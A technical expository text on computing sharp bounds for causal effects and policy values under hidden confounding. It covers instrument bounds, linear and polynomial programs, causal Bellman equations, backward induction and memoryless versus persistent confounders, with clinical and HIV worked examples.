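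### Why the program can improve on Manski's instrument bounds

Manski and Robins had already derived bounds for studies with an instrument. The offer of treatment is random, so people with and without it would have the same average outcome under any given treatment. Each group gives natural bounds on that average, and the true value must lie where the two intervals overlap. Combining the extreme values for treating everyone and for treating nobody then bounds the effect. In the cholestyramine trial, this simpler method gives the same result as the linear program.

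The overlap method does not always give the tightest bounds. Balke and Pearl invent a trial in which, without an offer of treatment, 55% of people go untreated, 45% take the treatment, and nobody recovers. With an offer, 45% go untreated and do not recover, while 55% take the treatment and recover. The overlap method gives a recovery rate of exactly 0.55 if everyone is treated and between 0 and 0.45 if no one is. These rates put the treatment effect between 0.10 and 0.55, while the linear program gives exactly 0.55.

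Everyone who took the treatment without an offer failed to recover, and everyone who took it with an offer recovered. An always taker would have the same outcome in both situations, so there can't be any. The 45% who took the treatment without an offer must be defiers, who go untreated when they get an offer. No untreated person with an offer recovered, so the defiers would not recover without treatment. The remaining 55% are compliers, who did not recover without treatment either. The recovery rate if nobody were treated is therefore 0. The overlap method misses this because it bounds the recovery rate under each treatment using only the outcomes of people who had that treatment. The linear program also uses the outcomes of treated people to determine whether they would have taken the treatment under the other offer.

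The difference can affect a decision. In another invented case from Balke and Pearl, a company mails samples of an antacid to randomly chosen households. In the records, 50% of the people who took the antacid developed ulcers, compared with 26% of those who did not. The overlap method bounds the effect on ulcer risk between −0.36 and 0.01, so the antacid may or may not reduce the risk. The linear program gives −0.23 to −0.15, so the antacid reduces the average risk by at least 15 percentage points. Ulcers are more common among users because people who already have stomach pain are more likely to take the antacid.

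For problems this small, Balke and Pearl also solve the program symbolically. The lower limit on the effect is the largest of eight expressions in the recorded frequencies, and the upper limit is the smallest of eight others. Four expressions in each list come from the overlap method. One of the new ones for the lower limit, with p(y, a | z) for P(Y = y, A = a | Z = z), is

p(1, 1 | 1) − p(1, 1 | 0) − p(1, 0 | 0) − p(0, 1 | 1) − p(1, 0 | 1)

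To check the expression against the table of types, we can replace each frequency with its sum of shares and collect the terms. Each type's coefficient is then at most its contribution to the effect, which is 1 for "helped", −1 for "hurt" and 0 otherwise. The expression therefore cannot exceed the effect, whatever the shares are. In the invented trial, it equals 0.55.

Such gains are probably uncommon in drug trials. Balke and Pearl prove that the simpler bounds are already sharp when a population contains no defiers, and there can be none when patients in the placebo group have no access to the drug, which is often the case. They also concede that the behaviour in their invented trial would be very unusual.

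Sometimes no set of shares fits the records, which means at least one assumption is false. For instance, people who take the treatment without an offer and do not recover cannot be of the same type as people who take it with an offer and recover. The frequencies of these two records therefore cannot add up to more than 1. But passing all such tests does not prove the assumptions. Palmer and colleagues simulated 10,000 people for whom the offer directly affected the outcome. The tests detected the violation when the offer raised the probability of the outcome by 0.2, but not when the increase was 0.05.

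### How quickly the list of types grows

A yes-or-no variable that depends on k other yes-or-no variables has 2 to the power 2ᵏ possible response functions, because there are 2ᵏ combinations of inputs and two possible outputs for each. Shridharan and Iyengar (2023), in *Scalable Computation of Causal Bounds*, multiply the numbers of response functions for all the variables to get the total number of types.

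Suppose every patient starts in the same state, receives a first action, moves to an intermediate state, receives a second action and then has a final outcome. Each variable is binary and may depend on everything before it. The first action has 2 response functions, the intermediate state 4, the second action 16 and the outcome 256. This gives 2 × 4 × 16 × 256 = 32,768 types, although the records contain only 16 different patterns. With a third action and another intermediate state, the number of types is 2⁶³, or about 9 billion billion. With four actions, it has 77 digits.

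Many of these types are redundant for any given question. With a fixed start, each type produces exactly one pattern of records, so the 32,768 types fall into 16 groups of 2,048, and all the types in a group enter the same equation. We can get the lower bound by assigning each group's whole share to a type with a bad outcome under the target policy, if the group contains one, and the upper bound by assigning it to a type with a good outcome, if there is one. Shridharan and Iyengar prove that merging types this way leaves the bounds unchanged, and they construct the smaller program without first listing all the types. If the starting state can take two recorded values and has no hidden common cause with later variables, the full list contains about 1.07 billion types and the pruned list at most 256.

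In the fixed-start case, the result is the natural bounds for the whole series of actions, because whenever a record departs from the target policy, its group contains types with either outcome. Listing the types of a more detailed model tightens the bounds only if the model also contains an assumption that restricts the types or their shares, as the instrument did.

### Why independent hidden variables make the problem harder

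All the programs so far let a single hidden variable affect every step, so the shares of the types can be any nonnegative numbers that add up to 1. An analyst may instead want to assume that the hidden influences at different visits are independent, with one hidden variable affecting the first action and the intermediate state, and another affecting the second action and the outcome. Under this assumption, there are 2 × 4 = 8 types for the first visit and 16 × 256 = 4,096 for the second. The share of patients who combine a given first-visit type with a given second-visit type is the product of two unknown shares.

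The records still give linear equations for each visit separately. But the value of a policy is the sum, over the intermediate states, of the probability of reaching each state under the first action times the probability of recovering from it under the second. Both probabilities are unknown, so the quantity to minimise or maximise contains products of unknowns, and the linear program becomes a *polynomial program*. In this case, one can use the order of the visits to work backwards one step at a time, as the next section describes.

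Products of probabilities cause difficulty because a mixture of two solutions may not be a solution. For example, suppose a hidden trait can be present or absent at each of two visits. The two traits are independent in a model where every patient has both, and in a model where no patient has either. In an equal mixture of these models, half the patients have both traits and half have neither, so the traits are strongly dependent. A search through such a set of models can stop at a point that is better than all its neighbours but not the best overall. Balke and Pearl warn that this produces false bounds, which are too narrow. Dropping the independence assumption makes the program linear again, and the resulting interval is valid but may be wider than necessary.

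In other models, the equations for the records also contain products. Gabriel, Sjölander and Sachs (2020), in *Nonparametric bounds for causal effects in imperfect randomized experiments*, study trials with missing outcomes. Assuming that the hidden variable does not affect who drops out adds information, but it also makes the equations nonlinear, so that information is harder to use. For these cases they derive bounds that are valid but not necessarily sharp.

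Bellot gives an exact test for when a single linear program is enough. The test covers models with discrete variables in which each *confounded component*, a group of recorded variables linked by shared hidden causes, has at most two such causes. The result depends partly on whether the question requires multiplying unknowns from different components. In the two-visit example, the effect of the first action on the intermediate state involves only one component and stays linear, while the value of a two-step policy involves both components.

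### Computing bounds for larger models

When the program is linear, software can derive the bounds automatically. *A General Method for Deriving Tight Symbolic Bounds on Causal Effects* (2020) describes a class of causal graphs and questions that always lead to linear programs, and so to sharp bounds. *Accessible Computation of Tight Symbolic Bounds on Causal Effects* (2022) presents causaloptim, software that takes a graph and a question and returns the bounds as formulas in the recorded probabilities. It finds them as Balke and Pearl did, by listing the corners of the region that the constraints define.

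Balke and Pearl designed their list of types for instruments, and it was unclear how to extend it to every causal graph. Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim (2021), in *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data*, extend it to every graph whose recorded variables are discrete. They prove that hidden variables with finitely many values can reproduce every interventional and counterfactual distribution that the graph allows. Each hidden variable needs as many values as there are combinations of response functions for the recorded variables in its confounded component. In the randomised offer example, the hidden variable needs 4 × 4 = 16 values, one for each response type. If one hidden variable affects the offer and the outcome and another affects the treatment and the outcome, each needs 2 × 4 × 4 = 32. The resulting polynomial program gives sharp bounds for any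 such graph, but solving it can take exponentially long, so Zhang and colleagues also propose random sampling methods that approximate the bounds.

Duarte and colleagues automated the exact approach in 2024 with an algorithm called Autobounds. The user supplies a graph, the data, any further assumptions and a causal question, and the algorithm builds the polynomial program. It then repeatedly divides the space of possible shares into smaller regions, computes a limit on the values each region could contain, and discards regions that cannot contain the optimum. If the algorithm runs to the end, the bounds are sharp. *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) explains that if the user stops the algorithm early, its certified outer bounds are still valid but may be wider than the sharp bounds.

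*Efficient Computation of Counterfactual Bounds* (Zaffalon, Antonucci and colleagues, 2023) approximates the interval from the inside. Its algorithm starts from many random guesses and adjusts each one until it fits the data. Each successful run yields one model, and the values of the causal quantity across these models form a range inside the true bounds. The method also estimates how far that range may fall short of them. This matters to a cautious decision-maker because, when the assumptions hold, an outer interval always contains the true value, while an inner one may exclude it.

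No method is likely to be fast for every model. Zaffalon and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even for polytrees, which are graphs with at most one path between any two variables. This means no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models* (2026) notes that exact methods may fail to converge in complex settings. For the linear class, Shridharan and Iyengar's pruned programs scale further, and in some cases they give the bounds as a formula, for example when several confounded treatments affect one outcome. For still larger graphs, Shridharan and Iyengar offer a fast approximation that lost little accuracy in their experiments.

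When the outcome is continuous, the list of response types is infinite. Balke and Pearl reduced cholesterol to a yes-or-no outcome by choosing a threshold, and the same calculation can be repeated for many thresholds. The average of an outcome between 0 and 1 is the area under the curve of the probability of exceeding each threshold, so integrating the bounds across thresholds gives bounds on the average. These bounds are valid but may not be sharp, because the bounds at different thresholds may be reached only under different models. *Bounding Causal Effects on Continuous Outcome* instead derives bounds directly for continuous outcomes in trials with imperfect compliance, and its approach extends to settings with many recorded background variables.

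## How are bounds on Q-values computed over many steps?

The two-visit problem at the end of the previous section was hard because the hidden influences at the two visits were independent, so unknown probabilities multiplied each other. The same independence allows a simpler method. A *memoryless confounder* is a hidden variable that takes a new, independent value at each step and has no direct effect on later steps. If the confounder is memoryless, one can bound the value of the last step, use the result to bound the step before it, and continue back to the start. Each step needs only the natural bounds for a single action.

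Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, gives the example of a central bank that adjusts its policy in response to oil price shocks. An earthquake in an oil field this quarter is little help in predicting the next quarter, so records that omit such events have a confounder that is plausibly memoryless. Bruns-Smith shows that in this case the recorded states still form a Markov decision process under a policy that uses only recorded information, with the interventional transition probabilities P(s′ | s, do(a)). The Bellman equation therefore holds exactly, but the records don't determine the numbers that go into it.

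### The causal Bellman equation

Let V(s) be the value of being in state s and following a fixed target policy π from then on. V(s) equals Q(s, π(s)), or an average of Q-values if π is stochastic. Q(s, a) is the average total reward if everyone in state s receives action a and follows π afterwards. As with the natural bounds, we split these people into those who would have received a under the behaviour policy and those who would have received a different action.

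The first group makes up a share P(a | s) of the people in state s. The records show their average reward, which we call m(s, a), and how often they moved to each next state. Their average total is therefore

m(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

This step requires the memoryless assumption, which guarantees that people who received a and moved to s′ have the same prospects as anyone else in s′. If the hidden variable persisted across steps, those people might be unusually healthy or unusually sick, and V(s′) would be the wrong value for them.

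The records contain nothing about how the second group would have fared under a. If every reward lies between L and H, their average total is at least L + γ min V and at most H + γ max V, where the minimum and maximum run over all states. We do not know V either, so we put its own lower limit V⁻ into the lower bound and its upper limit V⁺ into the upper bound:

Q⁻(s, a) = P(a | s) [m(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V⁻(s′)] + P(not a | s) [L + γ min V⁻]

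Q⁺(s, a) = P(a | s) [m(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V⁺(s′)] + P(not a | s) [H + γ max V⁺]

Zhang and Bareinboim call this pair the *causal Bellman equation* in their 2024 technical report, *Eligibility Traces for Confounding Robust Off-Policy Evaluation*. Several lines of the report's appendix mistakenly use the upper reward limit to prove the lower bound, but the equations in the main text use the correct limits. The published version, *Causal Eligibility Traces for Confounding Robust Off-Policy Evaluation* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025), also gives algorithms that estimate the bounds from samples. A related equation bounds the value of the best policy instead of a fixed one, by maximising over actions at each step.

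The bounds appear on both sides of their equations, but they can be computed by starting from any guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, as in the ordinary Bellman equation, so there is exactly one solution. The lower bound Q⁻ never exceeds the true Q. Applying the right-hand side of the lower equation to the true Q-values gives values no higher than the true ones, because it replaces the second group's actual prospects with the worst possible ones. Lower inputs never produce higher outputs, so each further round gives values no higher than the last, and the sequence converges to Q⁻. The argument for the upper bound is the same with the directions reversed.

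Zhang and Bareinboim state that the bounds are sharp, which can be shown by constructing a model that attains each one. In the model for the lower bound, the hidden variable at each step includes the action that the decision-maker is about to choose. Anyone who receives that action gets a reward and a next state with the recorded frequencies. Anyone who receives a different action gets the reward L and moves to the state with the lowest V⁻. This model reproduces the logged data because everyone in the data received the action that the decision-maker chose. Its Q-values solve the lower equation, so this single model attains Q⁻ for every state and action. The model for Q⁺ is the same, except that anyone who receives a different action gets the highest possible reward and moves to the state with the highest V⁺.

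### The clinic over many visits

The drug example becomes a sequential problem if the clinic treats an illness that keeps coming back. At each visit the doctor treats half of the patients, choosing them based on an unrecorded factor that is independent of what happens at other visits. Recovery from an episode gives a reward of 1. As before, 60% of the treated and 50% of the untreated recover. There is only one state, and the discount factor is 0.9.

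For the policy that always treats, the lower equation becomes

V⁻ = 0.5 (0.6 + 0.9 V⁻) + 0.5 (0 + 0.9 V⁻) = 0.3 + 0.9 V⁻

which gives V⁻ = 3. The upper equation is V⁺ = 0.8 + 0.9 V⁺, so V⁺ = 8. Always treating is therefore worth between 3 and 8, on a scale where 10 means recovery from every episode. The naive estimate, which takes the recorded recovery rate at face value, is 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. In the responder model the true value is 3, half the naive estimate.

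The interval has width 5, which follows from subtracting one equation from the other. When all states are alike, the width W satisfies W = P(not a) (H − L) + γW, so

W = P(not a) × (H − L) / (1 − γ)

Without the records, the total reward could fall anywhere in a range of width (H − L) / (1 − γ). The interval covers a share P(not a) of that range, the same share as for a single decision, so repetition does not make the records less informative relative to the range. By contrast, bounds that treat the whole series as a single action widen quickly as the series gets longer.

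The interval can be wider when states differ. Suppose an episode can be mild or severe. Among treated patients, 90% recover from a mild episode and 30% from a severe one, and their next episode is equally likely to be mild or severe. The doctor still treats half of the patients in each state. The average recorded recovery rate is still 60%, but the interval for always treating is wider.

| | Lower limit | Naive estimate | Upper limit |
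|---|---|---|---|
| All episodes alike | 3.00 | 6.00 | 8.00 |
| Starting with a mild episode | 2.48 | 6.30 | 8.83 |
| Starting with a severe episode | 2.18 | 5.70 | 8.53 |

The width is now 6.35 in both states. In the model behind the lower limits, every patient whom the doctor left untreated would have failed to recover on the drug and would have had a severe episode next. In the model behind the upper limits, the same patients would always have had a mild episode next. This uncertainty about the next state adds to the uncertainty about the reward, and its effect grows with the difference between the states' values.

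### Which next states are possible?

Zhang and Bareinboim test their causal Bellman equation on a grid of nine squares. An agent walks towards a goal while a wind sometimes pushes it one square further, and each step has a reward of −1. The behaviour policy can sense the wind, but the target policy cannot. In the top-left corner, the behaviour policy moves down unless the wind is blowing north or south, in which case it moves right. The data therefore never include a downward move from that corner that ends two squares below. If the agent moved down regardless of the wind, it would end there 10% of the time, when the wind blows south. The natural bounds on this probability are 0 and 0.2, since the behaviour policy chooses a different action 20% of the time. Standard methods give wrong values for the target policy, while the bounds from the causal Bellman equation contain the true values.

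The upper limits on this board are still higher than necessary. For the share of cases in which the behaviour policy would not have moved down, the equation assumes the agent could jump to the best square on the board, the goal. But no downward move from the top-left corner can reach the goal in one step, whatever the wind does. An analyst who knows this can lower the upper limit by taking the maximum over only the squares within reach. The sharpness result above therefore assumes that any state may follow any other.

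In large problems, it is hard to determine which states can be reached next, or even to search every state. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* approximates the worst next state by sampling possible states and keeping the one with the lowest estimated value. Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, work with simulated robots whose states vary continuously. In practice, they replace the best state anywhere with the best nearby state, using recorded movements to predict which states are nearby. This is more realistic because a robot can't move far in a fraction of a second. But the recorded movements are confounded, so the guarantee no longer strictly applies.

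### Working backwards from a final outcome

Alvarez and Ferrando explicitly include the set of possible next states in their model. They study a fixed number of steps with one outcome at the end, which is a known function of the final state. A state may contain the patient's whole history, and the transition probabilities may change from step to step. At each step, a memoryless confounder may affect the treatment and the next state. Besides the records, the analyst supplies a list of the states that could follow each state and action, and judges at which steps hidden confounding is possible.

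From these they build a set of candidate transition distributions for every combination of step, state and action:

- If nobody in that state received the action, the set contains every distribution over the possible next states.
- If some people received it and the analyst has ruled out hidden confounding at that step, the set contains only the recorded distribution.
- If some people received it and confounding is possible, the set contains every distribution that respects the natural bounds on each next state.

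The calculation then starts at the end. The value of a final state is its outcome. One step earlier, the lower limit for a state is the smallest average of the final values that any distribution in the set can produce:

V⁻ₜ(s) = min Σ q(s′) V⁻ₜ₊₁(s′)

where the minimum runs over all distributions q in the set for state s and the action that the policy prescribes there. Replacing the minimum with a maximum and V⁻ with V⁺ gives the upper limit. This procedure is *backward induction*.

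When confounding is possible, the minimisation is easy. Each next state gets its lower limit, and the remaining probability, P(not a | s), goes to the worst possible next state. This is the causal Bellman equation without the intermediate rewards, and with the search for the worst state restricted to states on the analyst's list.

In the three-visit course from the first section, the limits multiply from visit to visit. A patient completes the course only by responding to the drug at every visit, and the records at each visit look like those in the drug example. Before the third visit, a patient who has responded at both earlier visits will complete the course with a probability between 0.3 and 0.8. Before the second visit, the limits are 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and at the start they are 0.027 and 0.512. The naive estimate was 0.216. The true completion rate in the responder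 model is 0.027, which equals the lower limit.

### Why the steps can be bounded separately

Backward induction chooses the worst distribution for each state independently. This is valid only if every combination of choices corresponds to a model that the analyst considers possible. A set of models with this property is called *rectangular*, meaning that one can replace the transition distribution at any step, state and action with another from the same set, leave the rest unchanged, and still have a model in the set. In *Robust dynamic programming*, Iyengar (2002) proves that the main results of ordinary dynamic programming also hold for rectangular sets, for both finite and infinite horizons. Iyengar wanted to protect decisions from errors in the transition probabilities. Alvarez and Ferrando use the same algorithm but derive the sets from the records and the causal assumptions.

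An assumption that links different steps breaks rectangularity. For example, suppose a patient visits twice and benefits only from responding exactly once, because a second response amounts to an overdose. The chance of a response at each visit is between 0.3 and 0.8. If the analyst also assumes that this chance p is the same at both visits and doesn't depend on the first response, the probability of benefiting is 2p(1 − p), which is at most 0.5. Backward induction doesn't enforce this assumption. At the second visit, it sets the chance to 0.8 for patients who still need a response, who then benefit with probability 0.8, and to 0.3 for patients who have already had one, who then benefit with probability 0.7. Patients who miss the first response are therefore more likely to benefit, so it sets the chance at the first visit to 0.3 and gets an upper limit of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.77. That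 limit is valid but not sharp, since no model that satisfies the assumption attains it.

### Why the combined bounds are sharp

For any rectangular set, backward induction finds the exact lowest and highest values in the set. In their central theorem, Alvarez and Ferrando prove that the set built by their three rules contains exactly the transition behaviour that causal models could produce under the policy, given the records and the assumptions.

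One half of the argument shows that every admissible causal model falls inside the set. In any such model, when someone imposes action a, the people who would have received a from the decision-maker anyway move to each next state with the recorded frequency. The rest can move to any possible next state. The overall distribution therefore respects the natural bounds, so it belongs to the set.

The other half starts with an arbitrary distribution q from each set and builds a single causal model that produces all of them. In a state s where the policy prescribes a and confounding is possible, the construction that proved the one-step bounds sharp works again, with next states in place of outcomes. Under a, the people who received a keep their recorded next states, and the next states of the others make up the difference between q and the records. The lower natural bounds ensure that this difference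 is never negative.

Alvarez and Ferrando join the pieces by giving each step a hidden variable with a separate component for every state. The patient's current state determines which component takes effect, and all components are independent of one another and of earlier steps. The joint frequency of the action and the next state, given the current state, then matches the records at every step. Under the memoryless assumption, those frequencies determine how often each complete history occurs, so the model reproduces the entire distribution of the logged data. Any combination of distributions can arise this way, including those that backward induction selects for its two limits.

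The theorem includes the standard methods as special cases. If the analyst rules out hidden confounding at every step and the records cover every action the policy could take, each set contains a single distribution. The lower and upper bounds then both equal the value given by Robins's g-formula.

### Two periods of HIV treatment

Alvarez and Ferrando illustrate the method with invented data that Naimi, Cole and Kennedy published in 2017 to teach the g-formula. The data describe a million HIV patients with a high viral load, who may receive treatment at each of two visits. Doctors measure the viral load again at the second visit. The outcome is the final CD4 count in cells per cubic millimetre, and higher is better. The original analysis assumed no hidden confounding. Alvarez and Ferrando allow it at the first visit but not the second, so some unrecorded factor may affect both the first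 treatment and the next viral load.

Consider the policy of treating at both visits. At the second visit there is no confounding, so we can read the values directly from the records. Patients who received both treatments ended with an average count of 130.18 if their viral load at the second visit was low and 162.83 if it was high. (It may seem odd that the high group did better, but that is how the invented figures run.)

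At the first visit, half of the patients received treatment. Patients who received it and then had a low viral load make up 19.6% of the cohort, and those who received it and then had a high one make up 30.4%. If everyone had received treatment, the share with a low viral load would be at least 19.6% and at most 69.6%, depending on what would have happened to the untreated half. The lower limit on the final count puts that half in the less favourable group:

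0.696 × 130.18 + 0.304 × 162.83 = 140.1

The upper limit puts it in the more favourable one:

0.196 × 130.18 + 0.804 × 162.83 = 156.4

The same steps give limits for the other three fixed schedules.

| Schedule | Lower limit | g-formula | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat at both visits | 140.1 | 150.1 | 156.4 |
| Treat at the second visit only | 118.6 | 125.0 | 134.9 |
| Treat at the first visit only | 115.2 | 125.0 | 131.4 |
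| Never treat | 93.7 | 100.0 | 109.8 |

Treating at both visits is the best of the four schedules whatever the hidden factor's effect, because its lower limit of 140.1 exceeds the highest upper limit among the others, 134.9. It also beats schedules that depend on the viral load at the second visit. Treatment at that visit raises the average count in every group, so no rule for the second visit can do better than treating everyone, whether or not they were treated at the first.

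The intervals are narrow because the confounding can only change which viral-load group a patient ends up in, and for patients who receive both treatments the groups differ by 32.65 cells. The width is half of that difference, 16.3 cells. Backward induction produces an interval for every state, which shows where the width comes from. The intervals at the second visit have width zero, so all the uncertainty arises at the first. An analyst with money for one further study would therefore know to examine the decision at the first visit.

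The result depends heavily on assuming that there is no confounding at the second visit, which Alvarez and Ferrando don't claim is realistic for HIV treatment. Suppose there can be confounding at that visit too, and CD4 counts can range from 0 to 1,000. Only 31% of the patients who received the first treatment and then had a low viral load went on to receive the second, so this group's average count on continued treatment could be anywhere from 40 to 730. Working back to the start, the bounds become about 62 to 636 for treating at both visits and about 44 to 620 for never treating. These ranges overlap, so we can no longer tell which policy is better.

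The reason is the same as for a single decision. If hidden confounding is possible at every step and any state can follow any action, the records are compatible with a model in which actions make no difference, so every policy's interval contains the value of the behaviour policy. In the repeated clinic that value is 5.5, which lies within both the interval for always treating (3 to 8) and the interval for never treating (2.5 to 7.5). The memoryless assumption narrows the intervals, but it is not enough by itself to establish that one policy is better than another.

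Bruns-Smith says that bounds without further assumptions are "typically vacuous" and instead assumes a limit on the strength of the confounding. I think that description is fair for rankings when every step is confounded. It is too harsh for the value of a single policy that mostly agrees with common practice, and it doesn't apply to problems like the HIV example, where the analyst can confine the confounding to some steps.

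### What the limits depend on

Leaving a state off the list of possible next states can make the bounds invalid. In the HIV example, everyone survives to the second visit, and the list contains only a low and a high viral load. Suppose instead that the first treatment could kill some patients, and that death counts as a CD4 count of zero. None of the patients who received the treatment died, but the records don't show what it would have done to the others. If it would have killed all of them, treating at both visits would give an average of only 75.0, far below the supposed lower limit of 140.1. A hospital could rely on that limit only if it knew from outside the records that the treatment is not deadly. Listing too many states is safer, but it widens the intervals.

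The records give no information about what an action does in a state where nobody took it, even if the analyst is certain that there is no hidden confounding. Both methods can handle this case, but the resulting uncertainty spreads to other states. In the clinic example, if the doctor never treats a severe episode, the value of always treating, starting from a severe episode, could be anything from 0 to 10. A severe episode is then the worst possible next state when computing the lower bound and the best when computing the upper bound. As a result, the interval for patients who start with a mild episode grows from between 2.5 and 8.8 to between 0.6 and 9.9, even though the records on mild episodes haven't changed.

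Sharp bounds on two policies may not give sharp bounds on the difference between them, because the worst case for one policy and the best case for the other may require incompatible models. Treating at both visits and treating only at the first start with the same action, so they lead to the same unknown viral loads. The second treatment adds 24.90 cells for patients with a low viral load and 25.11 for those with a high one, so whatever the mix of the two groups, the true difference lies between 24.96 and 25.07. Subtracting the separate intervals gives a much wider range, from 8.7 to 41.3 cells.

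Subtracting one policy's bounds from another's sometimes gives sharp limits on the difference between them. For treating at both visits against never treating, subtraction gives a difference between 30.3 and 62.8 cells. These limits are sharp, although Alvarez and Ferrando do not claim so. The two unknowns are how the untreated patients would have fared with the first treatment and how the treated patients would have fared without it. Because these are different people, a single model can combine either extreme of one unknown with either extreme of the other.

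The problem is especially common with Q-values for the same policy, because they always share their later steps. In the one-state clinic, treating now and always treating afterwards is worth between 3 and 8. Skipping the drug once and always treating afterwards is worth between 2.95 and 7.95. Subtracting these intervals puts the advantage of treating now between −4.95 and 5.05. But everything after the current visit is the same in both cases and cancels out, so the sharp bounds are those for a single decision, −0.45 and 0.55.

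## Does it matter how long the hidden variable lasts?

The bounds in the previous section assume a memoryless confounder, and whether that is reasonable depends on what the records leave out. Alvarez and Ferrando contrast an acute symptom flare with chronic frailty. The flare may affect today's treatment and the patient's next recorded state, but then it is over. Frailty affects every visit, so it is a *persistent confounder*, which their method does not cover. Bruns-Smith thinks that the hidden variables of interest in medicine, such as socio-economic status or an undocumented chronic illness, are nearly always persistent.

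### Why a passing symptom averages out

Once someone imposes the actions, a memoryless hidden variable U can affect only the next state, and its value at each visit is independent of everything that happened before. Earlier visits therefore don't help predict the next state when the current state and action are known. Alvarez and Ferrando prove that, for any target policy, the recorded state follows a Markov process after the intervention.

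If U lasts, earlier results carry information about it. Suppose the responder model describes the clinic of the earlier sections, but the same half of the patients are responders at every visit. If everyone receives the drug twice, 30% recover at each visit. The patients who recover at the first visit must all be responders, so 60% of them recover at the second. Among the patients who do not recover at the first visit, two in seven are responders, so about 17% of this group recover at the second. If U were memoryless, 30% of each group would recover at the second visit.

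Bruns-Smith uses this distinction to say when robust dynamic programming applies. If the hidden variable is drawn independently at each step, one can bound the value step by step, as in the previous section. If it stays fixed, the problem is a *partially observed* Markov decision process, in which predictions generally depend on the whole history.

Putting the whole history into the state makes the process Markov by definition, but it does not make the bounds valid. Suppose we want the recovery rate at the second visit if everyone receives the drug at both visits. In the records, the doctor treats the same responders each time, and 60% of them recover at the second visit. Because no one treated at the first visit departs from the policy at the second, backward induction sets the value of each such history to exactly 0.6, and the lower and upper bounds at the start are both 0.6. The true rate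 is 0.3. The bounds are wrong because the patients treated at the first visit are all responders in the records, but would be the whole population if everyone received the drug.

### What the records imply if the hidden variable may last

Without the memoryless assumption, we can still apply the natural bounds to the entire course of decisions, treated as one action. Let M be the share of records in which every action matches what the target policy prescribes, given the history so far. If m is the average final outcome in these matching records, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

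lower limit = m × M

upper limit = m × M + (1 − M)

The width of the bounds is 1 − M. A record that follows the policy for four steps and departs from it at the fifth generally does nothing to narrow them, because the hidden variable may encode how that person would have fared under every other series of actions. In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) point out that one can always define the hidden variable this way.

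If the recorded action matches the policy half of the time at each of five steps, independently of earlier steps, then M = 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, and the width is about 0.97. If the confounder is instead memoryless, and the recorded distribution of the next state does not depend on the current state, then the last step has the same natural bounds in every state, with width 0.5. All states are then worth the same before the last step, so the earlier steps add no uncertainty.

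| Number of steps | Share of records that match throughout | Width if the hidden variable may last | Width if it is memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.969 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.5 |

With an average outcome of 0.6 in the matching records, the five-step interval runs from 0.02 to 0.99 if the hidden variable may last and from 0.30 to 0.80 if it is memoryless.

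The loss is smaller when the outcome is settled before the record departs from the policy. In the three-visit course, a patient who takes the drug at the first visit and doesn't respond has failed the course, whatever the doctor does next. The completion rate is highest if every patient who had not yet failed when the doctor first withheld the drug would have responded at that visit and all later ones. These patients make up 0.5, 0.15 and 0.045 of the population, for drugs first withheld at the first, second and third visits, and another 0.027 actually completed the course. The upper limit is therefore 0.722, compared with 0.512 for a memoryless confounder. The lower limit is 0.027 in both cases.

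The share M also depends on how decisions are correlated over time. If a doctor treats the same half of the patients at every visit, half of the records match the policy of always treating, however many visits there are, so the interval for that policy keeps a width of 0.5. An analyst can calculate M directly from the records without guessing how quickly they become uninformative as the number of visits grows.

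On four simulated tasks, Bruns-Smith compared bounds that assume independent draws of the hidden variable with those of Namkoong and colleagues, which allow it to persist. Only the first decision was confounded, and both methods limited the strength of the confounding. In one task, the target policy was worth 0.70 without confounding. The lower bound was 0.40 with independent draws and 0.03 with persistence allowed. In a small grid world, where the policy was worth −0.36, the two bounds were −0.41 and −2.39.

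Some of this gap may arise because the methods define the strength of confounding differently and because Namkoong and colleagues solve a relaxed version of the problem, which can make bounds looser. When Bruns-Smith gave both methods the same numerical limit, which favours the method that allows persistence, that method's bounds improved in two tasks but remained unusable in the other two.

### What exactly does "memoryless" exclude?

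Bruns-Smith assumes that the hidden variable has the same distribution at every step, regardless of the state. Alvarez and Ferrando let the distribution change from step to step but also require it to be independent of the current state. Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*, let it depend on the current recorded state, but not on anything earlier. This dependence sounds more realistic, since flares may be more common among patients whose recorded condition is severe.

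The bounds of the previous section are the same whether or not the hidden variable's distribution depends on the current state. Suppose flares affect 40% of severe patients and 10% of mild ones. At each visit, draw a new number W uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of the state, and say that a severe patient has a flare when W is below 0.4 and a mild patient when W is below 0.1. The state and W together determine whether there is a flare. The equations for the action and the next state already take the current state as an input, so W can replace the flare in them. Any model with a state-dependent flare is therefore also a model with a state-independent W, and both versions of the assumption give the same identified set.

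In both versions, one visit's hidden value can affect later visits only through the recorded state. This assumption allows a flare to have lasting effects if, for example, it raises a biomarker that the clinic measures at the next visit. The assumption fails if the flare leaves unrecorded damage that affects later treatment and recovery.

Kallus and Zhou use "memoryless" for a different condition. For each combination of recorded and hidden state, the ratio of its long-run frequency under the target policy to that under the behaviour policy must not depend on the hidden part. Their claim that this also covers a trait fixed at baseline does not hold in general, although a reviewer for the NeurIPS conference who questioned it later accepted it. Suppose responders are well 80% of the time on a drug and 40% without it, while other patients are well 40% of the time either way. If the behaviour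 policy treats patients at a random half of visits and the target policy treats them at every visit, responders are well 60% of the time under the first and 80% under the second. The ratio is 4/3 for responders and 1 for the others.

### How hard is each case?

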